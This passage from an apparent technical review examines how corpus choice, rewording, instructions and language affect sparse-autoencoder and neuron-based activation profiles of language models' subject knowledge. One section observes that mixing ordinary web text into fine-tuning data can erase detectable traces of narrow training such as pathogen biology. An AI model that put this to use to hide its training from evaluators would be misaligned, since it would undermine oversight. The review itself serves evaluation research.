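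These differences probably make the contrast look sharper than it is. Exam questions on all subjects share English grammar and stock phrases such as "which of the following", and this shared activity pulls every neuron's selectivity towards 25%. Format is unlikely to explain the whole contrast, because Chinese and English share almost no tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs. A fairer test would use encyclopaedia passages of equal length for both comparisons, translate the same articles for the language comparison, and score both by prediction error.

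Broad categories can also hide a neuron's preference for a narrower topic. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 9 on virology questions and 1 on all others, and virology makes up 5% of the biomedical questions. Its biomedical average is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.4, and its average on each of the other three subjects is 1. Its selectivity for biomedicine is 1.4/4.4, or 32%, although it is nine times as active on virology as on anything else. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that finer categories might reveal structure that their four broad ones hide.

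Their result also concerns neurons, which are rarely inactive. A sparse autoencoder feature can be zero on most texts and can therefore be much more selective, so the study does not rule out a useful subject profile built from features. The preprint is unfinished. Some of its references are placeholders, and the question counts for its three sources add up to 1,050 instead of 1,017.

### A dimension that follows the subject

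Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, studied the kind of highly active units that Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their count, and found several they could interpret. They examined the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A dimension is one position in the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find the dimensions most important to each of 57 subjects, they used 50 exam questions per subject and ranked the dimensions by the average size of their values.

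Dimension 334 ranked first for all four subjects that they examined closely. For each subject, they took the 100 tokens on which it was most active and sorted them by type. Biology terms made up 84% of these tokens on biology questions, chemistry terms 64% on chemistry questions, mathematical terms 53% on mathematics questions, and computing terms 44% on computer science questions.

Roh and colleagues describe the dimension as "a robust indicator for the chemistry domain" on chemistry text. On computer science text, they describe it as a high-level subject activator that responds to words such as "Python" and "sorting". Comparing several subjects let them see that it marks a text's topic, whatever that topic is. A researcher with only the chemistry questions, or only the computing ones, could reasonably have concluded that the dimension was specific to that subject. They found a similar dimension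 in Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked fifth for both biology and mathematics.

The prompt template may explain part of the pattern, because each prompt opened with a sentence that named the subject, such as "high school biology". Dimension 334 had an activation of 147.3 on "biology" and 146.6 on "mathematics", so its activation on the subject's name hardly distinguishes the two subjects. It also reached 131.3 on "school" in both subjects' prompts. Its average over the biology questions was about 115, although an activation of more than 2,000 on the marker that opens every prompt inflates this figure. The dimension is therefore strongly active on most text and somewhat more active on topical words. Repeating the analysis without the subject's name would show how much of the effect comes from the template.

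Mislabeling such a unit can visibly change a profile. The average size of a dimension on the biology questions was 1.17, so all 2,304 add up to about 2,700, and dimension 334 alone supplies about 4% of that total. In a profile computed from these dimensions, changing dimension 334's label from biology to chemistry would move about 4 percentage points from one subject to the other. Leaving out the most active units avoids this problem, but those units may matter for the model's performance. When Roh and colleagues set the top-ranked dimension for each subject to zero, accuracy fell by an average of 11.4 percentage points.

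Other dimensions responded to a narrower range of tokens. For dimension 2106, 73% of the top tokens on biology questions were biology terms, such as "mitochondria", while 54% of those on mathematics questions were general words. Dimension 1046 responded more to numbers and variables in mathematics but mostly to general words in biology.

Despite these changes, the dimensions may do the same thing in every subject. Mathematics questions contain few biology terms, and a list of the 100 strongest tokens gets filled even if all of the activations are weak. A label based on mathematics text would therefore be wrong for dimension 2106, as would one based on chemistry text for dimension 334. To label a unit well, researchers need to measure how strongly it activates on texts from its likely subject and from other subjects.

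### Choosing features from too few examples

Domain activation profiles built with sparse autoencoders still depend on the corpus, because researchers have to decide which features represent a subject. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, 2025) tested this decision with answerability, meaning whether a model can answer a question from the information it has, using a public dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2.

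To choose the features, they ran 2,000 questions through the model from SQuAD, a reading dataset in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. They kept the features whose activation on the last token best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then tested the same features on four other datasets:

- short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD
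- yes/no questions about a passage
- equations in which every variable has a known value or one does not
- questions about the age of a person who is either a famous actor or has an invented name

The best features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a classifier using the model's activations directly. Their performance varied across the other datasets. A few matched the classifier on the short passages, but they did badly on the yes/no questions. Several features in a late layer did well on equations, but those in an earlier layer did considerably worse. The classifier also had trouble, particularly with the famous actors, so the problem is not confined to sparse autoencoders.

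When Heindrich and colleagues searched for features on each dataset separately, they always found one that was more than 80% accurate. In the earlier layer, the features that worked well for yes/no questions, equations and actors differed from those selected using SQuAD. A researcher who measured only the SQuAD features could therefore have concluded that the model did not represent answerability in equations, even though the same dictionary contained a suitable feature.

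Groups of up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets. Choosing features using a dataset of yes/no questions often made transfer worse, perhaps because that dataset contained only one type of unanswerable question. Rewording the SQuAD instructions in five ways made little difference, so in this study the choice of dataset mattered far more than small changes in the prompt.

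Features for a subject such as virology, which has its own vocabulary, may transfer more reliably than features for answerability, which is more abstract. However, some subjects appear in very different forms. Chemistry can be written as prose, equations or strings of symbols for molecules, and features chosen on textbook prose may miss the other two.

### Finding stronger examples than a corpus contains

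Researchers can also search for the text that most activates a feature, instead of relying on the text in a corpus. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 205 features from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method starts from a text and repeatedly replaces single tokens, using the model's internal calculations to find replacements that increase the feature's activation. A penalty for improbable text keeps the result reasonably fluent. In two improved versions, another language model also occasionally rewrites the text.

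They compared these texts with the strongest examples in the Neuronpedia directory, which come from a large training corpus. Among texts of acceptable fluency, the optimised ones activated about 95–97% of features more strongly than the corpus examples did. To compare results across features, they divided each activation by the highest value among the corpus examples. On this scale, the three versions of the method averaged 3.1 to 3.8, and the corpus examples averaged 0.85.

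The averages are less reliable than the win rate. The scale is designed so that corpus examples never score above 1, yet one scored more than 35, so the scale must be inaccurate for some features. The researchers also selected the features by hand and excluded very common and very rare ones. The fluency filter allows some odd text, so a high score does not mean that ordinary prompts would activate a feature as strongly.

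Some of the optimised texts revealed errors in the labels. Judging from the corpus examples, one feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but texts about famous people of the past activated it more strongly. Another feature had a misleading published description and responded mainly to the number 1. Evaluators could easily miss such errors if they wrote their prompts to fit the description. To test a similar approach, Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o each feature's description and strongest corpus examples and asked it to write a text that would activate the feature. Its texts averaged only 0.45 on the same scale and beat the corpus examples for 17% of features.

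Automated search could help test whether a feature is inactive because of the choice of prompts. If a feature for a laboratory technique is inactive on every prompt in a corpus, but the search quickly finds a fluent text about the technique that activates it, then the choice of prompts explains the inactivity. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the method changes one token at a time and often gets stuck when several tokens need to change together. Even a successful search does not show that the model can answer questions about the technique.

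### When unrelated text reveals what a model learned

In all but one of these experiments, the findings depended on the texts researchers used. The exception is *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified what a model had learned from specialised training by running it on unrelated web pages.

They studied 33 models whose developers had fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a single narrow topic. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about a subject such as baking, and others gave risky financial or medical advice. The remaining models had learned to love cats or to hide a secret word in a guessing game. For each one, the researchers also had the original model from before the fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text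 and subtracted the activations in the middle layer. For the token at position $j$, the average difference over $N$ texts is

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations on that token. Both versions process the same text, so the subtraction removes much of what the text contributes and leaves what the fine-tuning changed.

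The differences on the first five tokens were enough to identify the fine-tuning topic. To interpret these differences, the researchers inserted them into the model and recorded which tokens it then predicted. Depending on the model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top tokens included "Culinary" even on web pages unrelated to food.

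The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to both versions of the model. The agent identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, it did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

### Why ordinary knowledge may leave no such trace

An evaluator usually cannot apply this method to what a model learned in its main training, because the calculation requires a copy of the same model from before it acquired the knowledge. If the model learned virology from scientific papers during that training, the developer might have an earlier checkpoint, but it would also differ in thousands of other subjects. Subtracting the activations of two models from separate training runs makes little sense, because position 334 in one need not correspond to position 334 in the other.

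A more important reason is the likely cause of the traces, which Minder and colleagues suspect is a form of overfitting. When every training text concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by permanently shifting its activations towards baking, and the shift then appears on any text. To test this explanation, they computed the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training texts, as the explanation implies. Two of the three models they tested also became better at predicting ordinary web text. The third became slightly worse, but replacing its activations along other directions had a similar effect.

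Ordinary training covers many subjects, so a permanent shift towards one of them would hurt predictions on the rest. Minder and colleagues approximated ordinary training by mixing web text into the fine-tuning data. One part web text to ten parts specialised text was enough to weaken the traces substantially. With equal parts, the agent's descriptions of the training no longer earned an average grade above 2 out of 5.

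The mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, so part of the trace may have disappeared because there was less to detect. This loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. They largely retained the facts while the trace on unrelated text faded, which is the case evaluators have to worry about.

Broader kinds of fine-tuning gave similar results. Training a model to be a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces. Fine-tuning on a whole field, which is broader than one set of facts but narrower than chat, left weaker traces that the researchers could only partly detect. A language model's main training is far more varied than any of these, so we should not expect its knowledge of virology to be visible when it processes random web pages.

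The method could still help someone who has an openly available model and a third party's fine-tuned version of it. A clear trace of pathogen biology on unrelated text would be good evidence that the third party trained its version on that subject. Finding no trace would be much weaker evidence that it did not, since mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data is easy and can remove most of the trace.

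## Experiments that change the wording, format or instruction

Two sentences can have the same meaning and still activate different features. If an evaluator rewords a set of biology questions and some of the active biology features go silent, the profile can change although the model and the content have not. Researchers quantify this with feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Let $A_i(x)$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active on text $x$ and 0 if it is not, and let $\text{Para}(x)$ be the possible rewordings of $x$. The sensitivity of the feature is

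$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\Pr_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x')=1\right]$$

The average covers only texts on which the feature was originally active. Suppose a vaccine feature is active on four texts, and someone rewords each text five times. If the feature is active on 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the rewordings, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6.

### Clear features that miss similar texts

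Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a looser version of this quantity, using new texts on the same theme instead of strict rewordings. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it was active and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. For a watermelon feature, the collected passages included one about a record for eating watermelon, and the new texts included a list of sorbet ingredients. The feature's score was the share of new texts on which it was active. GPT-4.1-mini saw the passages but no description of the feature, so an inaccurate one could not lower the score.

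In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features scored well, but of 1,347 features with highly accurate descriptions, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A feature can therefore fail to activate on many passages that fit its description, even if the description fits every passage that does activate it.

The new texts themselves might have been flawed, so the researchers checked 62 that had failed to activate their feature. Annotators compared these with the original passages without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

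Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one. A mathematics feature may fail to activate on a passage about algebra because the dictionary also has an algebra feature. This barely distorts a profile if both features are labelled "mathematics", but it would mislead an evaluator who tracked only the broad one.

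These averages cover the features that were easiest to test. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that often stopped activating when they shortened its passages. In the million-feature dictionaries, these rules removed up to 79% of the features.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

Strict rewordings gave much lower figures in a study of autoencoders that keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, attribute this to the cutoff that the rule creates. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the scores on a sentence are 9 for grammar, 6 for hospitals, 4.1 for viruses and 4.0 for dates. The virus feature takes the third and last place. If a rewording changes only the date score, raising it to 4.2, the virus feature drops from 4.1 to zero, although the evidence for viruses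 is as strong as before.

The researchers trained their autoencoders on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They had GPT-4o reword short web texts and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. They called a feature rare if it was active on 0.5–5% of a separate sample of activations, and common if active on at least half.

The average sensitivity of rare features was 0.650 with 3,072 features and $k$ = 32, and 0.585 with 12,288 features and $k$ = 128. The average for common features stayed above 0.95 in both. To separate the effects of dictionary size and $k$, Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. The table averages over the dictionary sizes. A cutoff counts as crowded when the last feature selected exceeds the next one by less than 0.01.

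| Features kept ($k$) | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average by 14.8 percentage points, while the averages for the three dictionary sizes differed by only 1.9 points. The autoencoders also reconstructed the original activations better as $k$ rose. An evaluator who picks the dictionary with the best reconstruction may therefore pick one with less stable rare features.

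Features that scored just above the cutoff were by far the most likely to disappear when a text was reworded. Huang and colleagues sorted the features on each text by how far their scores exceeded the cutoff and divided them into eight equal groups. Rewording removed 94.1% of the features in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those in the farthest. When a sentence saying that the band BIGBANG "transcends language" was reworded to say that it "surpasses language barriers", one rare feature fell from 128th place, the last available, to 155th.

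The 94.1% figure probably overestimates how often rewording turns off an active feature. The eight groups contain about 37,760 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include every feature the autoencoder selected. But when $k$ is large, some selected features were never active, because their scores are below zero and the autoencoder sets them to zero.

The researchers also report a 73% chance that a randomly chosen feature that dropped out had been closer to the cutoff than one that stayed. The drop rates of the eight groups would imply about 90%. The reported figure is probably lower because it comes from a stricter count, and it still supports their explanation.

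### Are specialised features less stable?

Specialised subjects such as virology or organic chemistry may depend on features that are active on very little text, so low sensitivity among rare features would be a serious problem for profiles of these subjects. If an evaluator relies on one feature with a sensitivity of 0.585, a single rewording has about a 41% chance of stopping the feature from activating.

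However, the "rare" features in this study are not very rare. In the largest dictionary, 11,892 features were active at least once, but the researchers left 74% of them out of their averages because they were active on less than 0.5% of the sample. That left 3,134 features. The radiology feature for a raised hemidiaphragm, active on about 0.03% of samples, would have been left out.

These features aren't necessarily even less stable. Tian and colleagues tested features that were mostly far rarer: in a dictionary with a million features and about 107 active per token, the average feature is active on roughly 0.01% of tokens. They found almost no correlation between frequency and sensitivity (−0.06). For a given dictionary size, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token, the opposite of what happened to rare features in GPT-2.

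The two methods differ in ways that could explain this. New texts about watermelon usually contain the word "watermelon", whereas a rewording deliberately replaces words. Keeping more features per token also gives each feature more chances to be active somewhere in a new text. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations of a text's tokens before passing them through the autoencoder, although they had trained it on single tokens. A virus feature that is strong on one word may be weak in that average and no longer be among the features kept. A profile normally passes each token through separately, so its features may be more stable than those measured in GPT-2.

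Results for newer models varied widely. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.987 to 0.929 as dictionary size and $k$ grew. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell from 0.672 to 0.647 when the researchers enlarged the dictionary and kept $k$ at 64. Most of the detailed evidence about the cutoff comes from GPT-2.

Sensitivity also depends on the texts. The same GPT-2 dictionaries that scored 0.585 on 148 pairs scored 0.467 on a separate set of 1,712 pairs. An extra training objective, which rewards the autoencoder for keeping a feature above its closest competitors after rewording, raised the score on the larger set to 0.555. The objective added only 1.7 points in Qwen and did not help in Gemma.

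### Features that depend on a few words

Rewording matters most when a feature responds to particular words instead of the content they usually accompany. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, checked for this in features that seem to represent reasoning. They ran worked solutions and ordinary web text through several models and chose the features whose activations differed most between the two, usually 100 for each model, layer and dataset. Worked solutions are full of words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature could tell the two apart by detecting those words.

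In the token-injection test, the researchers took the tokens that most strongly activated a feature and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. They then measured the change in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with the tokens} - \text{mean activation without them}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

In the main comparisons, inserting the tokens made 45–90% of the features significantly more active, with a $d$ of at least 0.2. This criterion is easy to meet, because 0.2 is a small effect and the researchers used the most effective of several ways to insert the tokens. Between 23% and 66% of features reached a $d$ of 0.8. In two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% reached 0.8, so dependence on single words varies a great deal between models.

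A separate measurement, the token-concentration score, does not alter the text. It asks how much of a feature's total activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens:

$$c_i = \frac{\text{activation of feature } i \text{ on its 30 strongest tokens}}{\text{activation of feature } i \text{ on all tokens}}$$

Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30–78% of the features had a score above 0.5, which means that 30 vocabulary items supplied more than half of their activation. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the share was 30% on mathematics problems and 73% on general questions. Part of this gap may come from differences between the features, because the researchers chose a new set of 100 for each dataset.

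Ma and colleagues then tested features that had responded little to inserted tokens. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, take passages that strongly activated each feature and reword them while preserving the reasoning. A rewording succeeded if the feature's activation fell below 5% of its highest value on the original passages. Gemini also wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. But Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a rewording that worked, so this shows only that such rewordings exist. Ordinary rewordings might suppress the same features much less often.

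### Why a sparse dictionary can favour words over content

Ma and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. Suppose that every text about reasoning shares one cue, such as a common word, while the rest of the content takes a different form each time. The cue adds a strength of $a$ in one direction. The varied content has a total strength of $b$ but spreads over $m$ directions, so that a typical direction receives only $b/\sqrt{m}$. A sparsity penalty reduces every score by a fixed amount $t$ and sets any score smaller than $t$ to zero. With $u = t\sqrt{m}/b$, the average squared strength of the varied content that survives is at most

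$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $m$ is 100 and $t$ is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. The varied content has a typical strength of 0.1 in each direction, so most of it disappears. Under the bound, at most about 5% of its squared strength remains. The dictionary here has a suitable direction for everything, yet its output mostly reflects the cue. This calculation shows how the problem can arise, but real autoencoders train on messier data, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

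The same could happen with a scientific subject. One passage might say that a virus enters a host cell and replicates, while another describes a tiny particle that gets inside living tissue and makes the tissue copy it. If the virology features depend on "virus", "host" and "replicates", they will be active on the first passage and mostly inactive on the second. A corpus that names its subject will then give a higher concentration than one that describes the same content in plain words. The opposite error is also possible, since an article about computer viruses may activate some of the same features.

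Dependence on particular words is less of a defect in a virology feature than in a reasoning feature, because a subject's vocabulary is part of what makes a text belong to that subject. It becomes a problem when an evaluator treats the activation as evidence of knowledge. An evaluator can test for this dependence by comparing activations on four sets of texts: virology passages with and without the usual terms, and passages on other subjects with and without those terms inserted. If the features activate on other subjects when the terms are inserted, but not on virology passages that lack them, the profile mainly measures vocabulary.

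Instructions can introduce the same words by accident. The template used by Roh and colleagues did this by naming the subject of every question. If only one of two corpora has such an instruction, that corpus may appear to contain more material on the subject.

### Reading a text and answering a question about it

An instruction can also change what the model does with a text. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared a version of ChatGPT-4o when it read a passage alone and when the passage was followed by a question, such as whether it contained violence. The passages included 2,610 that experts had labelled for content such as violence and harassment, about 10,000 film reviews, and 10,000 pairs of a factual question and one of the model's own answers.

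The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect a given property from the activations on the last token, a method called probing. In "prompted probing", the text includes a question about the property. Prompted probing was more accurate than ordinary probing on the last token, especially when the classifier had few labelled examples. With enough examples, an unprompted method did about as well on most of the tasks by using the maximum activation of each sparse autoencoder feature over the whole passage.

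Tillman and Mossing suggest that a model that has only read a passage leaves evidence of violence on the tokens where the violence occurs, while a question makes it combine that evidence at the end, just before it answers. This would explain both results, but they did not test the mechanism directly. Film reviews were an exception, probably because a model summarises the sentiment of a review at the end even without a question. For the reviews, using the last token worked better than taking the maximum over all tokens when there were few training examples.

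These experiments measured how accurately a classifier could detect a property, not the total activation of a subject's features. A question could make violence easier to detect without increasing the number or strength of violence features. The comparison also changed the format of some passages, because the researchers left conversations in chat format when they asked no question but converted them to plain text when they added one.

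### Where in the prompt to measure

The position of a question determines which activations it can affect. In a language model that processes text from left to right, the activations on a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A question or instruction can therefore change the activations on every token after it, but not those on a passage that comes before it. Tillman and Mossing used this property to save computation by processing a passage once and then adding a different question after it for each category. In their tests, naming the category before the passage as well as after it improved accuracy only slightly.

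Suppose an evaluator adds a 20-token question after a 400-token passage about genetics. A profile computed only from the passage does not change. A profile averaged over all 420 tokens changes a little, because the question supplies about 5% of them. A profile computed from the last token can change completely, because that token is now at the end of the question, where the model must answer, instead of at the end of the passage. Two evaluators could therefore use the same passage and question but disagree about whether the question matters because they measured different tokens.

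The last token may also reflect the answer more than the subject, as in the multiple-choice pilot by Armstrong and colleagues, where activations grouped by answer letter. The passage tokens are usually better for profiling the content, while the last token is more useful for studying what the model has computed in response to a question. If the model retrieves a fact only when prompted for it, a profile of the passage may miss that knowledge.

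### How an instruction shifts the same content

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how activations change when the content stays the same but the requested task changes. They gave three language models the same texts with pairs of instructions, such as requests for a story's topic and for its emotion. They also tested three models that accept images. For every model, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt.

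The two instructions' activations differed more in deeper layers. Relative to the size of the activations, the squared difference rose from 0.0001–0.01 in the early layers to 0.1–1 near the top. A profile from a late layer is therefore more likely to depend on the instruction, at least if it uses the last token.

To describe the change, the researchers looked for a single rule that would turn the activations under the first instruction into those under the second. They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before:

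- add the same list of numbers to the activations on every text
- rotate all the activations together and rescale them by one factor
- rotate them and rescale each axis separately
- mix the dimensions in any linear way
- apply a small neural network

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each rule on some of the texts and tested it on others. The first rule, a uniform shift, explained the largest share of the change, but it moves every text by the same amount and so leaves the distances between them unchanged. When the instruction was about emotion, stories with the same emotion also moved closer together in the late layers. Linear mixing was the first rule that came close to reproducing this. They also inserted the transformed activations into a model that had received the first instruction. Its output moved towards a response to the second instruction, and the more flexible rules had a stronger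 effect.

Even a uniform shift can change a profile. For a single feature $i$, the encoder's score is $u_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, with learned weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$. If an instruction adds the same list of numbers $s$ to every text's activations, the new score is

$$u_i' = w_i \cdot (x + s) + b_i = u_i + w_i \cdot s$$

so every text's score changes by the same amount. Suppose a biology feature has a threshold of 2 and scores 5, 3 and 1 on three texts. It is active on the first two. If the instruction lowers every score by 1.5, the scores become 3.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and the feature is active on only one text. Its mean activation falls from 2.67 to 1.17, although the differences between the texts' scores are the same as before. Comparing subjects under the same instruction does not fully remove the effect, because the threshold affects weak scores more than strong ones.

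Rewording an instruction matters less than changing the task. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that their fitted rules remained largely accurate when they reworded the second instruction. Heindrich and colleagues likewise found in their answerability study that different wordings of the instructions made little difference. For an evaluator comparing two models, it probably matters more whether one was summarising a text while the other was answering a question than whether the instruction said "describe" or "explain".

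### Why averages can stay steady

A profile can be stable even if many of its features are not. Sensitivity measures how often a feature stays active on the texts that activated it before rewording, so it doesn't count texts that activate the feature only afterwards. Suppose a biology feature is active on 100 of 1,000 texts and has a sensitivity of 0.58. After rewording, it stays active on 58 of those 100 texts. If it also becomes active on 42 others, it is still active on 100 texts, and its average activation can stay the same even though 42 of those texts are new.

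The gains and losses will rarely match exactly. If the 84 changes are independent and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the number of texts on which this feature is active will typically change by about $\sqrt{84}$, or 9, which is a 9% change in how often it is active. For 200 such features that vary independently, the typical change in their combined frequency is only 0.6%. Features do not vary independently in practice, so the real figure would be larger, but an average over many features and texts will still be much steadier than one feature on one text. Gains and losses can also cancel within a subject, as when a rewording deactivates a feature for "virus" and activates one for "pathogen".

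Researchers who select features from many examples benefit from the same averaging. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, searched for personality features using pairs of sentences that described the same situation but opposite behaviour, such as extraverted and introverted reactions to it. The two sentences in a pair had the same structure, so most differences in wording that were unrelated to personality would cancel. For each feature, the researchers calculated

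$$\Delta f_i = \left|\,P(\text{active on one kind of sentence}) - P(\text{active on the opposite kind})\,\right|$$

and kept the features with a large difference. They then amplified or suppressed each candidate inside the model and kept only those that steadily changed the personality expressed in its answers.

Suppose a feature is active on 60% of 500 extraverted sentences and 20% of their introverted counterparts. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points if the sentences are independent. Rewording could change which extraverted sentences activate the feature without changing the 60%, and the feature would still be an obvious choice. Zhang and colleagues argue that sparsity makes this kind of search robust to noisy data. However, a reliable difference between two large sets does not make the feature a reliable test of any single sentence, and in this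 example it misses 40% of the extraverted ones.

Averaging over many texts cancels out the effects of a prompt change only if gains and losses are about equally likely. If an evaluator replaces every technical term with plain language, the virology features may stop activating on many texts and start activating on hardly any new ones. An instruction that lowers a feature's score on every text has a similar effect. Using 100,000 texts instead of 1,000 would then measure the lower value more precisely, but would not restore the original one.

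An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by running both versions of each text and counting gains and losses separately. For independent texts, McNemar's test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. With 42 losses and 40 gains, the result is 2/√82, or about 0.2, which chance could easily produce. With 42 losses and 5 gains, it is 37/√47, or about 5.4, which is very strong evidence that the new wording makes the feature less active on this corpus.

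## Experiments that change the language

Translation replaces almost every word of a text but keeps most of its meaning. So if an evaluator runs the same biology questions in English and in Malayalam, a language of southern India, any difference between the two profiles should come mainly from the language. Researchers make such comparisons with parallel texts, which present the same sentences in several languages. Flores-200, for example, contains translations of the same English sentences into 200 languages.

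Parallel texts have only nearly the same content, because a translation can be wrong or clumsy and a technical term may have no established equivalent. The number of tokens also changes, because models often split words in less common languages into more pieces. The extra tokens lower a feature's mean activation, as they do in any longer text.

### An activation gap between languages

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ten languages in Gemma 2 2B. They classed English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian as high-resource languages, meaning that models have plenty of training text in them. Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi made up the medium-to-low-resource group. For each layer, they defined the gap between the groups' mean feature activations as

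$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

The gap was 18.06% in the first layer, peaked at 26.27% in layer 6 and was still 19.89% in the last, layer 25. Yet the model's activations before the sparse autoencoder were similar for English phrases and their translations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, stayed above 0.7 in nearly every layer.

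The high similarity may be weak evidence of shared meaning. Roh and colleagues found that dimension 334 of the same model is strongly active on almost any text, and such dimensions would make even unrelated phrases look similar. Comparing each English phrase with translations of other phrases would show how much of the 0.7 similarity comes from the content.

The choice of phrases favored English. Sin and colleagues started from Neuronpedia's English examples and kept those on which a feature reached at least 80% of its highest value. Almost any other text would activate the feature less, even another English sentence on the same subject. This probably helps explain why all nine other languages, including Spanish and Chinese, had lower activations than English.

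Phrase selection is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two groups of languages, because the researchers used neither Spanish nor Malayalam to select phrases. Translation quality is a more likely cause. The researchers cut each phrase to seven tokens around its strongest activation and translated these fragments by machine. Without the full sentence, a translation program could easily turn a biological "cell" into a prison cell, in which case a biology feature would correctly fail to activate. Such programs tend to make more mistakes in low-resource languages, and the researchers acknowledge that these errors may have biased their comparison. Professional translations of whole sentences would give a fairer test.

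The dictionary could also contribute. It belongs to the Gemma Scope collection, which Google trained mainly on English text, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. If Gemma represents a concept slightly differently in Malayalam, an autoencoder trained on little Malayalam may have no suitable feature for it. The measured activation could then be weaker than in English even if the model responds just as strongly.

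Even the size of the gap is uncertain. Sin and colleagues also report each language's activation as a fraction of the English level, averaged over all layers. The four high-resource languages other than English average 0.44, and the other five average 0.21. This difference of 23 percentage points is almost the same as the average of the published gaps over the 26 layers (22.6%), so the published figures seem to be percentage points of the English level. Under the researchers' own formula, the gap between these two averages would be about 52%.

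### Features that respond to a language

Some features respond to the language of a text whatever its subject, much like the language-selective neurons that Armstrong and colleagues counted. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them with Flores-10, a ten-language subset of Flores-200. They gave each feature $s$ a monolinguality score for each language $L$:

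$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

Here $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation on text in language $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average of its mean activations in the other languages. A feature that averages 12 on Chinese text and 1 across the other languages scores 11 for Chinese. Using 100 parallel sentences, the researchers found that most languages had one feature that scored much higher than the other features.

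Removing a language's top two features from the activations made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on other languages. The features did not fully separate related languages. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, French and Spanish shared one of their top two features.

These features also respond to the surrounding text. When Deng and colleagues put Spanish text before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on the noun, and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. The profile of Malayalam questions with English technical terms may therefore differ from a simple mixture of a Malayalam and an English profile.

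The monolinguality score depends on the scale of the activations. A feature that averages 50 in Spanish and 45 everywhere else scores 5, more than a feature that averages 4 in Spanish and zero elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes SAE-LAPE, a method that avoids this by ignoring the strength of activation. It starts with the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active in each language, then divides these fractions by their sum to get values $p'_k$ that add up to 1. Their entropy is

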